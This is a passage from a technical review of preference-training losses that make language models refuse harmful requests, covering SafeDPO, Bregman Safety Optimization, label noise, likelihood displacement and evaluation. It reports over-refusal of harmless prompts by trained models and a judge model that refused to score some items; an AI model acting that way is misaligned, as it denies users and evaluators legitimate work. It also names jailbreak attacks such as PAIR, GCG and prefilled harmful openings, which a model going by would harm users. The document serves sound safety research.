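A more realistic case has β = 0.1, at least 1% safe responses on every prompt, and a target of 0.1% unsafe responses. If annotators never split by more than 99 to 1 over two responses to the same prompt, the rewards for one prompt span at most 4.6, and the bound is 4.6 + 0.46 + 0.69, or about 5.7. If the most lopsided split is 9,999 to 1, the bound rises to 10.4. At small β, nearly all of the required penalty comes from the range of the rewards, which is unknown.

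Kim and colleagues' preprint requires some single safe response to have a probability of at least δ, whereas the published version requires this only of the total probability of all safe responses. The second assumption is milder because any particular sentence is very improbable under a language model. At β = 0.1, for example, a refusal with a log-probability of −60 would add 6 to the preprint's bound.

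Kim and colleagues use this bound to show that the finite-penalty model approaches the hard-constraint model as C grows. The bound doesn't give a way to set SafeDPO's margin, Δ, because SafeDPO never trains with C, and once it has swapped the pairs, Δ no longer acts as a penalty of that size.

### Bregman Safety Optimization

Nguyen and colleagues do train with C. Their starting point is the ratio of the probabilities that the ideal finite-penalty model gives to two responses:

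$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} \cdot \left(\frac{P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)}{P(y_l\succ y_w\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \cdot\, e^{-C(h_w-h_l)/\beta}$$

The first factor is the reference model's ratio, the second is the annotators' odds on helpfulness, and the third corrects for safety. In the example, the factors for the harmful answer against the safe one are 0.5/0.3, e¹ and e⁻⁵. Their product is 0.031, which matches 2.4% divided by 78.4% in the table.

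Nguyen and colleagues then rearrange the formula so that the annotators' odds stand on one side and everything else on the other. With u for β times the log-ratio gap, the two sides are

$$R_{\mathrm{data}} = \frac{P(y_l\succ y_w\mid x)}{P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)}, \qquad R_\theta = e^{-\left(u + C(h_w - h_l)\right)}$$

If the two are equal for every possible pair, the trained model is the ideal one. Training therefore needs a measure of how far apart they are, and Nguyen and colleagues use the Bregman divergence. It takes a convex function φ and measures the error in estimating φ at one point from its tangent line at another:

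$$\varphi(R_{\mathrm{data}}) - \varphi(R_\theta) - \varphi'(R_\theta)\,(R_{\mathrm{data}} - R_\theta)$$

The error is zero only when the two ratios are equal. Nobody can observe R_data for a single pair, but it drops out when the divergence is averaged over the annotators' choices. Apart from a constant, this leaves a loss that a team can compute from the model and the labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_\varphi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\varphi'(R_\theta)R_\theta - \varphi(R_\theta) - \varphi'(1/R_\theta)\big]$$

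*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) had already introduced such a family for ordinary preference data, with DPO as one member. Nguyen and colleagues add the safety term.

Every strictly convex φ gives a loss with the same ideal solution, but the losses weight pairs differently during training. R_θ is large when the model ranks a pair wrongly or hasn't yet reached the margin, and small when the model has gone well past it.

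| Loss | Weight on a pair | At R = 1 | As R grows | As R shrinks to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | R/(1+R) | 0.5 | levels off at 1 | falls to 0 |
| KLIEP | R + 1 | 2 | grows | falls to 1 |
| Least squares (LSIF) | 2R² + 2/R | 4 | grows | grows |
| Scaled Basu, λ > 0 | (R^(1+λ) + R^(−λ))/4 | 0.5 | grows | grows |

In this table, λ is a setting of the scaled Basu loss, not the multiplier above. The logistic choice gives log(1 + R_θ) = −log σ(u + C(h_w − h_l)), which is SafeDPO's formula with Δ = C.

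Nguyen and colleagues prefer the scaled Basu loss because its weight keeps growing on mixed pairs that the model has not yet separated. They say less about pairs the model has already separated well, shown in the last column. On these pairs, the logistic loss's weight approaches zero, but the scaled Basu weight with λ = 0.2 never falls below 0.38 and rises again as the gap widens. If some annotators preferred the other response, their choices produce an opposing gradient. If none did, the loss on that pair keeps falling without limit.

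#### The experiments

Nguyen and colleagues trained the public instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion) on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K. They compared their method with supervised fine-tuning, Safe RLHF, SafeDPO and SACPO, which trains first for helpfulness and then for safety. They scored the responses with two networks, one for helpfulness and one for harm. A run on one H200 GPU took about 20 minutes for Qwen and 45 minutes for Llama.

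Their method ranked first on both helpfulness and safety with both models, by a clear margin on Qwen and a smaller one on Llama. It again ranked first on both measures when they repeated the Llama evaluation with DeepSeek-V4 as the judge. SafeDPO was fairly close on safety but less helpful.

Part of this lead may come from tuning. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight values of C and six of λ on the Qwen model, and report the sweeps using the same measures as the main comparison. They list settings for their own runs but not for the SafeDPO baseline. The results also appear to come from single runs.

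The best penalty was 30, and the best λ was 0.2. Results were a little worse at 0.3 and 0.5, and both helpfulness and safety collapsed at 0.6 and 1.0. Nguyen and colleagues think a large λ gives mixed pairs so much weight that pairs with matching labels can no longer stabilize training. The growth in the table's last column could also contribute. Once a pair of safe responses reaches u = 10, its weight is about 1.9 with λ = 0.2 but 5,500 with λ = 1, even though the model already ranks the pair correctly. A team trying this loss should start with a small λ and watch the gap on pairs of safe responses as well as on mixed pairs.

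### Swapping changes the target

The theorem behind Bregman Safety Optimization applies to the original data, in which annotators sometimes prefer the unsafe response. Suppose many annotators compare a safe response with an unsafe one, and a share p = σ(r_safe − r_unsafe) of them find the safe one more helpful. Let u be β times the gap in favor of the safe response. The average logistic loss is

$$-\,p\,\log\sigma(u - C) \;-\; (1-p)\,\log\sigma(C - u)$$

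which is lowest at

$$u = C + r_{\mathrm{safe}} - r_{\mathrm{unsafe}}$$

For the safe and harmful answers in the example, with C = 5, the best u is 5 + 1 − 2 = 4. This finite target leaves the harmful answer with the 2.4% shown in the table.

If the team swaps the pairs first, the safe response is the preferred one in every pair, and the only remaining loss is −log σ(u − C). This loss decreases as u grows, so the optimal u is infinite for any C, and the optimal model is the same as under the hard constraint.

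Nguyen and colleagues derive their loss without swapping and show that SafeDPO is its logistic case, but the algorithm they run swaps and drops pairs. Their claim to recover SafeDPO exactly therefore holds for the formula but not for the data SafeDPO trains on. They treat the swap as a substitute for a very large penalty C and fairly call the resulting loss a surrogate. However, a surrogate for an infinite penalty has a different solution from a loss with a penalty of 5 or 30. With C = 5, annotators who applied the penalty would still choose the harmful answer over the safe one 1.8% of the time. Swapping removes those choices, so the target is no longer finite.

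Skipping the swap to get a finite penalty did poorly in the closest published test. In the ablation described earlier, Kim and colleagues added the margin to plain DPO on all pairs, which in effect trains with the logistic finite-penalty loss on unswapped data. At β = 0.1 and C = 10, the bound allows at most 0.1% unsafe responses, provided the rewards span less than about 9 and the reference model gives safe responses at least 1% probability on every prompt. The trained model was unsafe on 48% of the test prompts.

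The theorem assumes that the model can set the gap of each pair independently, which a real network can't do. The margin nearly removes the training signal from pairs with an unsafe winner, which are probably the pairs that train a network to distinguish safety from helpfulness. Results like this one are the main support for swapping, and the equivalence proofs add little.

### An optimum that training never reaches

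A language model gives every possible response some probability, however small, so no finite weights satisfy the hard constraint. SafeDPO can only approach it, and how closely depends on when training stops.

A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. It uses only the safe and the harmful answer from the example, sets β = 1, and treats u as a single number that training can move freely. One unit of time is how long a pair at full weight takes to gain 1. The table shows the harmful answer's share of the two.

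| Training time | Δ = 0 | Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 10 | 15.9% | 0.013% |
| 100 | 1.7% | 0.00009% |
| 1,000 | 0.17% | 0.000008% |

Without a margin, training ten times as long cuts the harmful share to roughly a tenth. With a margin of 10, the harmful share is almost zero by time 10. It approaches zero in both columns, so Kim and colleagues are right that the margin doesn't change the optimum, but the margin changes the model a short run produces.

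Kim and colleagues accept part of this. They write that the margin mainly affects the course of training and has little effect on the final level of safety, although a very large margin can do damage in a finite training run. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they describe SafeDPO without a margin as about as safe as Safe RLHF and report that adding the margin improves safety further.

Even with the margin, the trained model still violates the constraint. In SafeDPO's human study, five raters judged 94.3% of its responses safe, so about one in 18 was unsafe. The model behaves as if it had been trained under a small budget, although no one set one. A team that needs a particular level of safety has to measure it on generated responses and adjust Δ and the length of training until the model reaches that level.

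β also loses its usual role. On a pair of safe responses, DPO aims for a gap equal to the difference in reward divided by β, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference model. On a mixed pair, the target is infinite, and dividing it by β makes no difference. β still affects the speed of training and the gap at which the margin loses its force, but it sets no limit on how far the model can move.

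Ordinary DPO has the same weakness on most real datasets, because when each pair has only one label, no dissenting label limits the gap. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* describes the general problem as overoptimization, in which a model fits the inaccuracies of an explicit or implicit reward model and drifts away as a result. A second annotator could in principle disagree about an ordinary pair, but more annotators wouldn't help with SafeDPO's mixed pairs, because the rule puts the safe response first whatever they say about helpfulness. Only the shrinking weight, the learning rate and the end of the run limit the gap on those pairs.

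### Prompts that lose all their pairs

SafeDPO and the practical version of Bregman Safety Optimization both drop pairs in which both responses are unsafe. If a prompt has no other pairs, it disappears from the training data.

Pairs with two unsafe responses are dropped, which happens most often on prompts where the reference model is most likely to respond unsafely. If the reference model wrote the pairs and half of its responses to a prompt are safe, a quarter of the pairs will have two unsafe responses. If only 10% are safe, 81% of the pairs will, and if 1% are safe, 98% will. At the 10% level, a prompt with five independent pairs has a 35% chance of losing all of them. The proofs avoid this problem because they average over every pair the reference model could produce, including the rare ones with a safe response.

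Like Kim and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues drop these pairs because the ideal model gives both responses almost no probability. This is true at the end of ideal training, but at the start the model may give such responses most of its probability. If no pair remains for the prompt, only generalization from other prompts can reduce that probability.

Keeping the pairs wouldn't reliably solve this. Training on two unsafe responses may make both less likely, but the loss constrains only their relative probability and doesn't ensure that the freed probability goes to safe responses. The prompt needs a safe response, which a team can get by having a model write a refusal or a safe redirection and then checking it. Pairing it with one of the unsafe responses turns a dropped pair into a mixed one and requires generating only one response.

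The SafeDPO preprint keeps these pairs, the published paper drops them, and each proves its own rule valid. Both rules are compatible with an ideal model that gives unsafe responses no probability, so the equivalence proof doesn't show which one to use. That choice has to be based on how the rules work in actual training.

### A bounded trade-off

Bi-factorial preference optimization has no constraint in its objective. Zhang and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a single reward that combines helpfulness and safety. In their main setting, α = 0.5, a safe response's reward is always 0.5 to 1.5 higher than an unsafe one's. Training therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the safe response by between e^(0.5/τ) and e^(1.5/τ), or between 1.6 and 4.5 when τ = 1.

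If all three pairs in the example count equally, the best fit at τ = 1 gives the refusal 24%, the safe answer 50% and the harmful answer 26%. At τ = 0.1, the harmful answer's share falls to 0.001%. But lowering τ also shifts the balance between the two safe responses, making the safe answer 42 times as likely as the refusal instead of twice as likely. A finite penalty can reduce harm without changing that ratio. To do the same with the bi-factorial loss, a team would have to change the targets for mixed pairs separately.

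The theorem assumes pairs generated by the model in training, while Zhang and colleagues train on a fixed dataset. They note that DPO does too, but that precedent supports their method less than it seems to. DPO's targets are differences between rewards, so they are consistent with one another, and with enough data the solution is the same whichever pairs are common. The bi-factorial targets conflict, as the earlier example with four responses showed, so the best fit is a compromise that the most frequent pairs influence most.

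The effect can be large. With τ = 0.01 and all three pairs equally common, the best fit puts the safe answer 33 nats above the refusal. If 90% of the responses are the harmful answer and the other two make up 5% each, the gap shrinks to 5 nats. Most of the evidence about the safe answer and the refusal then comes from comparing each with the harmful answer, and those comparisons have the same target for both. A safety dataset full of harmful responses can therefore teach the model to avoid harm but little about which safe response is better. This is another reason to include pairs in which both responses are safe.

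In one respect, training on a fixed dataset is better than the setup in the theorem. As stated, the theorem minimizes a loss over pairs sampled from the model being optimized. If that model almost always gave the same response, almost every pair would compare the response with itself, and the loss would approach zero even if the response were harmful. The proof that no other minima exist treats the loss as a simple quadratic, which is correct only if the sampling probabilities are fixed. With a fixed dataset they are, so a model that collapses to one response is still penalized for the comparisons it gets wrong.

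### Responses missing from the data

All of these proofs need comparisons that cover every response the model might give. Nguyen and colleagues explicitly assume that the data distribution has "full support." Real datasets contain only a handful of the practically unlimited possible responses to each prompt.

Suppose the example has a fourth response, a second harmful answer that appears in no pair. The loss depends only on the ratios among the other three. As long as those three keep their proportions, a model that never gives the fourth response has the same loss as one that gives it 99% of the time, even with perfect labels and unlimited training.

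*Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues) points out the same kind of gap in DPO. DPO's loss may have several minimizers, and only one of them has the relationship to the true reward that the theory requires. Adding safety labels, a margin or a penalty to the known responses doesn't remove the other minimizers.

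How a model treats unseen responses depends on how it generalizes. A network that lowers the probability of one set of burglary instructions will usually lower that of similar ones, which is presumably why these methods work as well as they do. The proofs don't cover this generalization, so they don't establish how far it extends to a new type of harm or a differently worded attack.

In *C2-DPO*, Asadi et al. (2026) add constraints to DPO to guard against probability displacement during training, and report that it outperforms ordinary DPO on several language models. They used standard preference datasets, so it remains to be tested whether such constraints would keep probability away from harmful responses that no annotator has labeled.

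## How training goes wrong and how to detect it

A training run can reach a low loss and still leave the model less safe, less useful or unchanged. Most of the failures below occur because the loss compares two fixed responses to each prompt, while users see whatever the model writes.

### The preferred response becomes less likely

Because the main losses depend only on the log-ratio gap, they can fall even while the preferred response loses probability. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this *likelihood displacement*. Probabilities sum to one, so the lost probability must go to some third response. This is harmless if that response rewords the same refusal, but it could also be a harmful answer.

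In the simplest experiment, OLMo-1B, a small open model, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never" as the answer to a single question. The average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01. After five training steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40. By step 25, most of the probability had moved to variants of "no" that begin with a space, so two checkpoints from the same run could give opposite answers.

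This happens because a model scores each token by multiplying an internal vector, which summarizes the text so far, by that token's vector. Training on this pair moves the internal vector along the difference between the vectors of "No" and "Never", so whatever the two words have in common cancels out. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each token's vector is a single number and training raises the internal value by 2.

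| Token | Token's vector | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | +1 | 5% | 76.9% |
| No | −1 | 80% | 22.5% |
| Never | −2 | 15% | 0.6% |

The gap between "No" and "Never" has grown by 2 nats, as the loss demands, but the model now usually answers "Yes".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts which pairs cause displacement. Let s_w and s_l be the sums of the internal vectors that the model computes along the preferred and the other response. The *centered hidden embedding similarity* is

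$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle s_w, s_l\rangle - \lVert s_w\rVert^2$$

A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly. Computing it takes one pass over the data. On groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, the ranking by score matched the ranking by displacement exactly, while the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

One safety experiment used about 370 unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench. Two chat models each wrote two responses per prompt, and a judge model marked each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were ranked above non-refusals, and a small reward model broke ties. One epoch of DPO, meant only to train refusal, cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%.

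For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, lowered refusal rates as much as training on the original data. Training on pairs of one human-labeled refusal and one human-labeled non-refusal didn't cause this drop, and it made the preferred responses more likely. That run used a fifth of the learning rate used for the original data, which may explain part of the difference.

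If this pattern holds for safety-labeled data, mixed pairs are the least risky kind. SafeDPO also keeps pairs of two safe responses, which may both be refusals when the prompt is dangerous. The bi-factorial loss keeps those pairs as well as pairs of two unsafe responses. Its squared form does not prevent the problem, since Razin and colleagues saw the same collapse of "No" when they trained OLMo-1B with IPO, which also uses a squared loss.

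The likelihood of the preferred response can also fall in mixed pairs. In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa plotted this likelihood for one of their eight models, Gemma-2-9B, and it dropped sharply under both DPO and SafeDPO. SafeDPO may widen the gap between the responses in a mixed pair mostly by making the unsafe one less likely, which can also make similar text less likely.

The warning sign is a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses, logged separately for each kind of pair. A fall alone doesn't prove harm, so the next step is to generate responses from the model and see what it now produces instead.

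In the SORRY-Bench experiment, adding an ordinary fine-tuning term, which directly raises the probability of the preferred response, stopped the refusal rate from falling. Keeping only the 5% of pairs (about 18) with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate further, but keeping more than 15% made it fall again. A team with a large dataset could filter only the pairs of two safe responses on dangerous prompts, where the risk is highest, and keep all other pairs.

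### Refusing harmless requests and writing worse answers

*Suan* also measured refusals of harmless requests and the quality of ordinary answers. The table shows its results averaged over the eight models. OR-Bench, like XSTest, tests over-refusal, and MMLU tests general knowledge. A judge model scored AlpacaEval answers from 1 to 5. The last row shows results for the paper's own loss, described below.

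| Training | Attack success, HarmBench | Refusals, XSTest | Refusals, OR-Bench | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 39.6% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.31 | 59.0% |
| DPO | 4.8% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.93 | 54.6% |
| IPO | 26.3% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 4.30 | 58.3% |
| SafeDPO | 5.1% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 3.15 | 49.9% |
| Suan loss | 11.6% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.37 | 57.7% |

SafeDPO refused fewer harmless requests than DPO at about the same level of safety. The DPO runs appear to have used only pairs that ranked a safe response above an unsafe one, while SafeDPO also learned from pairs of two safe responses. This fits the earlier suggestion that pairs of two safe responses teach a model when not to refuse.

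SafeDPO reduced quality much more in some models than in others. Qwen-3 and Falcon-3 scored about 4.0 on AlpacaEval and lost less than three points on MMLU. Gemma-2 fell from 64% to 33% on MMLU and from 4.37 to 2.13 on AlpacaEval, below its score before any instruction training. On NoveltyBench, which asks for several answers to the same prompt, Gemma-2's answers scored 9.86 out of 10 for diversity but only 1.12 for usefulness, so they were probably incoherent. The likelihood curves above also come from Gemma-2, so they may show an unusually bad case.

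A broken model also distorts the safety results, because a judge can easily score nonsense as harmless. Gemma-2's 3.3% attack success rate on HarmBench looks excellent when viewed alone.

The high learning rate of these runs, 2e-4, is a likely cause of much of this damage, and compressing the models to 4-bit precision may have added to it. Zhao and colleagues, whose balanced version of DPO appears below, trained SafeDPO baselines at 3e-6 to 5e-6 and saw almost no loss in mathematics, with GSM8K scores going from 71.2% to 71.5% for Qwen2-7B-Instruct and from 39.0% to 38.4% for Mistral-7B-Instruct. They didn't measure refusals of harmless requests, though, so a lower learning rate may fix answer quality without fixing over-refusal. Too large a margin can also hurt quality, as Kim and colleagues found at Δ = 50.

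Raising β may not correct a model that has moved too far from the reference model. *Suan* swept β on Llama-3.1 and found that neither DPO nor SafeDPO moved predictably closer to the reference model as β rose. For SafeDPO, β had only weak control, as expected from the arithmetic in the previous section. At β = 0.01, the quality of DPO's answers collapsed.

#### A loss with separate regularization

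The Suan loss penalizes movement away from the reference model in a term of its own. With y_w as the preferred response,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(d+\tau) + \beta\sum_{y\in\{y_w,y_l\}}\log\cosh\!\left(\tfrac12\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right), \qquad d = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}$$

This τ is unrelated to the τ in bi-factorial preference optimization. It enters with the opposite sign from SafeDPO's Δ, so it weakens the pressure on pairs the model already ranks correctly. The experiments used τ = 1 and β = 0.1.

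The second term applies to each response separately. If both responses lose 20 nats, DPO's loss stays the same, but the Suan loss rises by about 1.9. The second term also gives training a stopping point. Its pull on a response can't exceed β/2, or 0.05, and the first term's push drops to that level once d reaches about 1.9 nats, when the safe response is about seven times as probable as the unsafe one. SafeDPO would keep pushing past that point, which is one reason to expect the Suan loss to be gentler but less safe, as the table shows. In the β sweep, raising β brought the model steadily closer to its reference.

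The effect of response length on the loss deserves more attention than the paper gives it. The formula for d uses raw log-probabilities, which favors short responses. In the first section's example, the refusal had a log-probability of −60 and the detailed harmful answer −120. With the refusal preferred, d is 60 and the pair's weight is about 3 × 10⁻²⁷, so the pair has almost no effect on training. This may help prevent over-refusal, since short refusals get little reinforcement, but it could also leave the probability of long harmful answers almost unchanged.

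The comparison is somewhat biased toward the new loss because Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned τ on Llama-3.1 using three of the benchmarks they later used for the comparison, while they ran the baselines with published defaults. Still, all eight models refused harmless requests far less often with the new loss than with SafeDPO, and tuning τ on one model is unlikely to explain that difference.

#### Choosing different data

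Changing the preference pairs may help as much as changing the loss. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) argues that safety pairs often reward refusals the model would rarely write itself, and that training on them teaches refusal as a shortcut. It proposes choosing preferred responses that are safe, helpful and natural for the model. The method scores candidates with a reward model and a cost model. It uses them only to prepare the data, but a team that adopts it still gives up some of the simplicity of binary labels.

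Even with harmless pairs in the data, the result depends on the model. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) fine-tuned Arabic-capable models and then applied DPO with 10,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful pairs. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate fell from 18.6% to 13.7% on harmless prompts and from 92.4% to 89.5% on harmful ones. Llama-3-8B's rose from 22.0% to 31.3% on harmless prompts and from 92.8% to 96.2% on harmful ones. With an earlier version of the data, one Llama run refused 74.8% of harmless prompts, while a nearly identical run refused 29.5%.

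*DOG-DPO* (2026) measures over-refusal on the 250 safe prompts of XSTest. It counts a partial refusal as half a refusal, so that answers with only a little help among many warnings also count.

### Wrong safety labels

With perfect labels, SafeDPO's ideal gap on a mixed pair is infinite, with or without a margin. A few wrong labels change that.

Suppose that in a share q of the mixed pairs both labels are reversed, so that SafeDPO prefers the unsafe response, and that the model can't tell these pairs from the rest. Let u be β times the gap in favor of the response that is really safe. The average loss on mixed pairs is

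$$-(1-q)\log\sigma(u-\Delta)\;-\;q\log\sigma(-u-\Delta)$$

and it is lowest where the two groups pull equally hard:

$$(1-q)\,\sigma(\Delta-u) = q\,\sigma(\Delta+u)$$

Without a margin, the solution is u = log((1 − q)/q). With 5% of pairs reversed, that is log 19, or about 2.9. With a large margin, σ(Δ + u) is almost 1, and the solution is close to

$$u \approx \Delta + \log\frac{1-2q}{q}$$

which is about 12.9 for Δ = 10. The margin now changes the best model as well as the path to it. Nguyen and colleagues call the margin a heuristic, because it doesn't follow from the objective. On real data it works as a setting for how far to trust the labels.

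The table gives these solutions in nats, using β = 0.1 for SafeDPO. For the bi-factorial loss at τ = 0.01, the best gap is the average of the correct and reversed targets.

| Mixed pairs reversed | SafeDPO, Δ = 0 | SafeDPO, Δ = 10 | Bi-factorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | infinite | infinite | 100 |
| 1% | 46 | 146 | 98 |
| 5% | 29 | 129 | 90 |
| 10% | 22 | 121 | 80 |
| 20% | 14 | 111 | 60 |

All three keep favoring the safe response, and SafeDPO with a margin is the least affected. Losses whose weights grow without limit do much worse. For the scaled Basu loss of Nguyen and colleagues, at their best settings of C = 30 and λ = 0.2, the same calculation with 5% of pairs reversed gives u ≈ 1.2, when C alone would suggest a value of at least 30. The model violates a reversed pair so badly that the pair's weight overwhelms those of the correct pairs. Their cap on update size should reduce this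 effect, but a team with noisy labels has good reason to prefer SafeDPO's bounded weights.

A pair's safety labels are completely reversed only when the classifier mislabels both responses. If its errors are independent and equally common on safe and unsafe responses, a 5% reversal rate corresponds to only about 81% accuracy. Single mistakes are more common. A classifier that wrongly flags 5% of safe responses makes 9.5% of the pairs with two safe responses look like pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. SafeDPO then applies the full margin against the flagged response, even if it was the more helpful one. Wrongly flagged responses are likely to be ones that discuss dangerous subjects responsibly, so these errors could directly cause over-refusal.

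Label errors tend to have a high loss. At the optimum for Δ = 10 and 5% reversed pairs, a correct mixed pair has a loss of about 0.05 and a reversed one about 23. Sorting mixed pairs from highest to lowest loss partway through training should therefore put many of the errors near the top, for people to check and correct. The average loss on mixed pairs can't fall below about 1.2 in this case unless the model learns to recognize individual pairs. A training loss well below that level, with a higher loss on held-out pairs, suggests that the model is memorizing the errors.

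These figures come from a simplified calculation in which every mixed pair has the same gap. A team can check its own setup by training a second model with 5% of the labels reversed and comparing it with the first.

### Good metrics and unchanged behavior

DPO training scripts usually report a reward margin (β times the log-ratio gap) and an accuracy (the share of pairs with a positive margin). Both can look perfect even when training has achieved nothing useful.

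*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three failed attempts to make a 1.7-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model refuse harmful requests. The first used existing preference pairs and over-optimized without making the model safer. The third used about 28,400 third-party pairs along with a second public dataset and didn't improve safety either.

The second attempt is the most informative because it paired a good refusal with the model's own harmful answer. After 153 steps with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 1e-6, the margin reached 1.03 and the accuracy was almost 100%. Yet the model refused none of the 16 held-out harmful requests and none of the four training prompts tested.

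This wasn't likelihood displacement, because the preferred response, a refusal, had a reported reward of +0.85. Its log-probability had therefore risen by 8.5 nats, making it about 5,000 times as probable. But spread over, say, 50 tokens, that rise is only 0.17 nats per token. If the model had begun its answer with the refusal's first word 1% of the time, it would now do so 1.2% of the time. Once the model opens with words that commit it to helping, it doesn't generate the rest of the refusal.

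Menezes and colleagues similarly explain that the training metric scores each token given the correct earlier tokens, whereas in use the model has to choose the first one itself. They attribute the failure to the model's strong tendency to comply and the small dataset. The learning rate, which was low for an adapter, may also have contributed. The *Suan* runs, which also used adapters, had a peak rate 200 times higher and made models much safer, but greatly reduced their quality.

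Ordinary fine-tuning worked for the Portuguese model, using 1,539 refusals mixed with helpful answers to sensitive but harmless requests and with general data. The final model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful prompts and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones. In a separate test, raising the share of general data from 10% to 50% cut refusals of harmless prompts from 32.4% to 5.9%, although the test had only 34 such prompts, so this was a drop from eleven refusals to two. If a base model almost never refuses, a stage like this before preference training gives the preference loss some refusals to reinforce.

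The evaluation can also fail unnoticed. The model that judged the Portuguese answers refused to score two of the six safety questions in one benchmark, whatever the answer was. The averages left those questions out, and the same thing had happened in eight earlier evaluation files.

### Learning the two responses unequally

A model can also fit one response of a pair much better than the other. Zhao and colleagues measure this with an estimate of mutual information, which is how much the prompt reduces the model's uncertainty about each next token. In the two models they examined, the estimate tended to be higher for the safe response on harmful prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF, and higher for the less preferred response on harmless prompts.

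They split the data in half by the size of this imbalance and ran DPO on each half. The unbalanced half produced larger reward margins but a less safe model. For Mistral-7B, the difference was 1.3 points on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, and 4 points (eight of 200 prompts) on XSTest's unsafe prompts. These differences are too small to prove much, but they are consistent with the Portuguese result that a larger margin doesn't mean a safer model.

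Balanced DPO gives the log-ratio of the better-understood response a smaller weight and the other response's log-ratio a larger one. If the estimate of understanding is twice as high for the safe response as for the unsafe one, the published setting gives the safe response a weight of 0.52 and the unsafe one 1.48. A second factor keeps the overall size of the update close to DPO's. On Qwen2-7B, 92.0% of responses on StrongREJECT were safe with Balanced DPO, compared with 84.0% for DPO and 86.5% for SafeDPO. Using the weights without the second factor gave 85.3%, so most of the gain needed both changes.

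Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, propose nearly the opposite correction. They point out that DPO's weight on an example shrinks as the gap between the two responses widens, even if the gap comes entirely from suppressing the harmful response, so training stops reinforcing the refusal too early. When they placed the start of a harmful answer before the refusal, their DPO model gave the refusal's tokens a lower probability than the original model did. Their loss, DOOR, trains the refusal with ordinary fine-tuning at constant strength and uses a separate term to suppress the harmful answer. It also trains the model to refuse after the first few words of a harmful answer.

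Such openings are a common attack. They succeeded against Llama-3-8B 54.7% of the time before training, 21.0% after DPO and 5.5% after DOOR. DPO also raised refusals on XSTest from 40.9% to 45.6%, while DOOR left them nearly unchanged at 40.7%.

On a harmful prompt, balanced DPO often weakens the training pressure towards the safe response, while DOOR strengthens it. Both methods reportedly improve safety over DPO, so we can't tell which response needs more weight just from the fact that DPO learns from them unequally. SafeDPO's margin doesn't correct an imbalance in either direction, because it prolongs the pressure on both responses equally. For a first attempt, adding a fine-tuning term on the safe response is simpler than using balanced DPO or DOOR, and it also guards against likelihood displacement.

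Training for longer can also cause overfitting. Over ten epochs, most of the gain in resistance to attacks came in the first epoch, and DPO lost more general ability than the other methods as training continued. But models often refused fewer harmless prompts with more training, so stopping at the first checkpoint that resists attacks may leave a model that refuses more than it needs to.

Improvement against one kind of attack can also hide a decline against another. In the SafeDPO baseline that Zhao and colleagues trained from Mistral-7B, the share of safe responses rose from 32% to 78% under PAIR, an attack that rewrites a request until it works, but fell from 77% to 47% under GCG, which appends a string of optimized characters. The GCG test used only 25 base prompts, but a drop that large would justify further checks before release.

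### What to log and test

- **Each response separately.** Log the average change in log-probability for the preferred and the other response, split by kind of pair. If the preferred one falls, generate text and see what has replaced it.
- **The gap in nats, on training and held-out pairs.** Divide the reported margin by β, and compare the result with the length of the responses. A gap of 10 nats over 50 tokens may change nothing a user would notice.
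- **The pairs with the highest loss.** After the first epoch, read the 50 worst mixed pairs and correct any wrong labels.
- **Generated answers to two sets of prompts at every checkpoint.** Use about 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones that sound dangerous, none of them from the training data. At a rate of 10%, 200 prompts give a margin of error of about four points.
- **What the answers contain.** In the human check by Zbib and colleagues, only 25 of the 44 answers that failed to refuse a harmful prompt were actually harmful. The rest were partial refusals, confused text or safe redirections.
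- **More than one attack.** Include prompts with the start of a harmful answer already filled in.
- **Ordinary usefulness.** Run a general benchmark and read 20 everyday answers, which will reveal incoherent text faster than any score.
- **The judge.** Count the items it declines to score, and have people grade a sample of the rest.
- **Repeat runs.** Train the chosen settings with three random seeds before trusting a difference of a few points.

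## Comparison with training against an explicit cost model

Safe RLHF, which the label-based losses try to simplify, trains a separate network to score harm and then uses reinforcement learning to keep the average score low. In the only published timing comparison, it took about 25 times as long as SafeDPO. It is harder to tell whether the extra work produces a better model, because nearly every direct comparison comes from papers that propose the simpler methods.

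### How Safe RLHF works

Dai and colleagues' method requires more from annotators than SafeDPO does. Annotators mark a response safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then rank the responses to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

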